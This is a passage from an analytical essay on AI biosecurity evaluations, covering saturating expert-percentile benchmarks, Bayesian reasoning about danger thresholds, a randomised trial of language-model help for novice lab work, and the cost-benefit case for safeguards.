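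A decision this close depends on exact equating unless the model and the specialist answer the same questions. The simplest solution is for the laboratory to give both the same problems from its own work. That would also show whether the model is good at the laboratory's topics, which a percentile for virology as a whole can't show.

### When every model outscores the panel

Once a model outscores the whole panel, its percentile and the lower bound on its population percentile can't rise any further. SecureBio's virology score rose from 52.0% for GPT-5.5 to 57.8% for GPT-6 Astra, which raised the odds of a right answer by about a quarter, but the percentile and the lower bound stayed the same because GPT-5.5 had already outscored the whole panel.

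Beating the panel also becomes weaker evidence about the threshold. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a model has crossed it, after seeing that it beat the panel, are

new odds = old odds × *P*(beats the panel, if it has crossed) / *P*(beats the panel, if it has not)

Suppose there is a 5% probability, before testing, that a model has crossed the threshold, and that a model that has crossed it would beat the panel 95% of the time. If only 20% of models that have not crossed it would beat the panel, a win raises the probability to 20%, enough to justify safeguards if the cutoff is 10%. If 90% of them would beat it, a win raises the probability only to 5.3%. As beating the panel becomes normal for new models, the result stops distinguishing dangerous models from any that pose no added danger.

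Raw scores remain informative for longer than expert percentiles. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the newest OpenAI model shows "mixed changes" relative to earlier models and no distinct step up in biology. OpenAI kept the High rating for both GPT-6.2 models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

Scores can also reach a limit and stop measuring progress. OpenAI suspects this has happened with two of its four High tests, the tacit knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench, and is considering retiring them. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) still listed both at the end of October.

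One alternative is to test models against unpublished results. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes Bio-Probe, an OpenAI test in which a model estimates the probability that an experiment supports a given hypothesis. Seven academics supplied the 21 private results used as answers. Because the answers come from experiments, a model can keep improving its score after it has overtaken every expert, and it gains nothing by repeating a mistaken consensus. With only 21 results, though, the test can detect only large differences between models. Turner also describes a test of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow a model can carry out on its own, which is closer to the Critical threshold than a comparison with virologists answering questions.

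### From written answers to laboratory work

A model's skill at answering questions is useful to a novice only if the novice can turn the answers into results at the bench. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site tested whether novices could do this, in the largest randomised trial of its kind. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

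The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main laboratory methods. The organisers randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone first had four hours of training in using language models. They then worked without human guidance for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks that included cell culture and molecular cloning. The organisers set goals but gave no instructions, and participants had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

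Participants could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. One of these models, o3, had outscored 94% of SecureBio's virologists. The main measure was whether participants completed all three core tasks.

| Outcome | Language models and internet | Internet only | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.759 |
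| Completed cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Completed cell culture, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

The language models made no significant difference to the main measure. The result for regular attenders is significant by the usual standard, but it leaves out 25 people and is one of many comparisons. Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that language models multiply the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

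Signs of a benefit were clearer in the intermediate steps. The group with language models had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, and it succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. But the models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and reagents for molecular cloning. Participants who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

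Results on written tests are very different. Zhang and colleagues found that access to language models raised novices' accuracy on written and computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) compares the two studies and concludes that the mental obstacles to dangerous biology are falling faster than the physical ones. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next, whereas experts who write test questions already use the right technical terms.

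The trial was too small to rule out a moderate benefit, because few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without language models and 40.4% with them. Specialists and skilled forecasters surveyed had predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

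Those figures can be used to calculate how far the main result should change someone's mind. Suppose a developer had put a 20% probability on language models doubling the odds, and 80% on no effect. A trial like this would find no significant effect 64% of the time if the odds had doubled, and about 95% of the time if there were no effect. The null result therefore lowers the 20% to about 14%, still above a 10% cutoff for adding safeguards. If the developer had instead put 20% on a tripling, the null result would lower that to about 7%, and the developer would no longer add safeguards on that ground. This calculation ignores the more positive results for intermediate steps.

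### Whether to act on test scores anyway

The main arguments for acting on written tests are that they are faster than trials and that a developer can later relax needless safeguards but can't undo a disaster. SecureBio can test a new model in a week, before its release. Active Site's trial took eight weeks, and Hong and colleagues published it six months after it ended. By then, most of the models it tested had been replaced. If developers waited for a similar trial of each new model before acting, they would release the model before they had the results.

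Newer models may also help more than those from 2025, and people are getting better at using them. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate of the risk from leading models. Their participants had to do all the bench work themselves. *From Protocol to Pipette* points out that neither study covers a novice who designs an experiment with AI and leaves the physical work to trained staff or an automated laboratory.

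However, safeguards place a daily burden on users, mostly students and scientists with legitimate questions. For work that could be used for good or harm, OpenAI trains its models to give the general public high-level insights and to withhold details a novice could misuse. If the physical work stops most novices, such restrictions may prevent little harm. A developer that adds safeguards whenever a model outscores experts will also add them to nearly every new model, so the test won't help it decide which models need them. The most direct study so far also found no significant effect on the most important outcome.

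These objections show that a high score doesn't prove a model is dangerous, but the decision rule doesn't require proof. If *N* is 1 and *F* is 9, the critics would have to show that the model has less than a 10% chance of being dangerous, and one small trial of older models isn't enough for that. Their argument is stronger if safeguards block so much useful research that *N* is as large as *F*. The cutoff is then 50%, and neither the tests nor the trial makes a convincing case that the chance is that high.

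Developers can reduce the cost of needless safeguards by choosing safeguards that affect fewer legitimate users. OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 to answer sophisticated biology questions that its public models may refuse, and relies on vetting the organisations that use it. If vetted access halved that cost, from 1 to 0.5, the cutoff would fall from 10% to about 5%.
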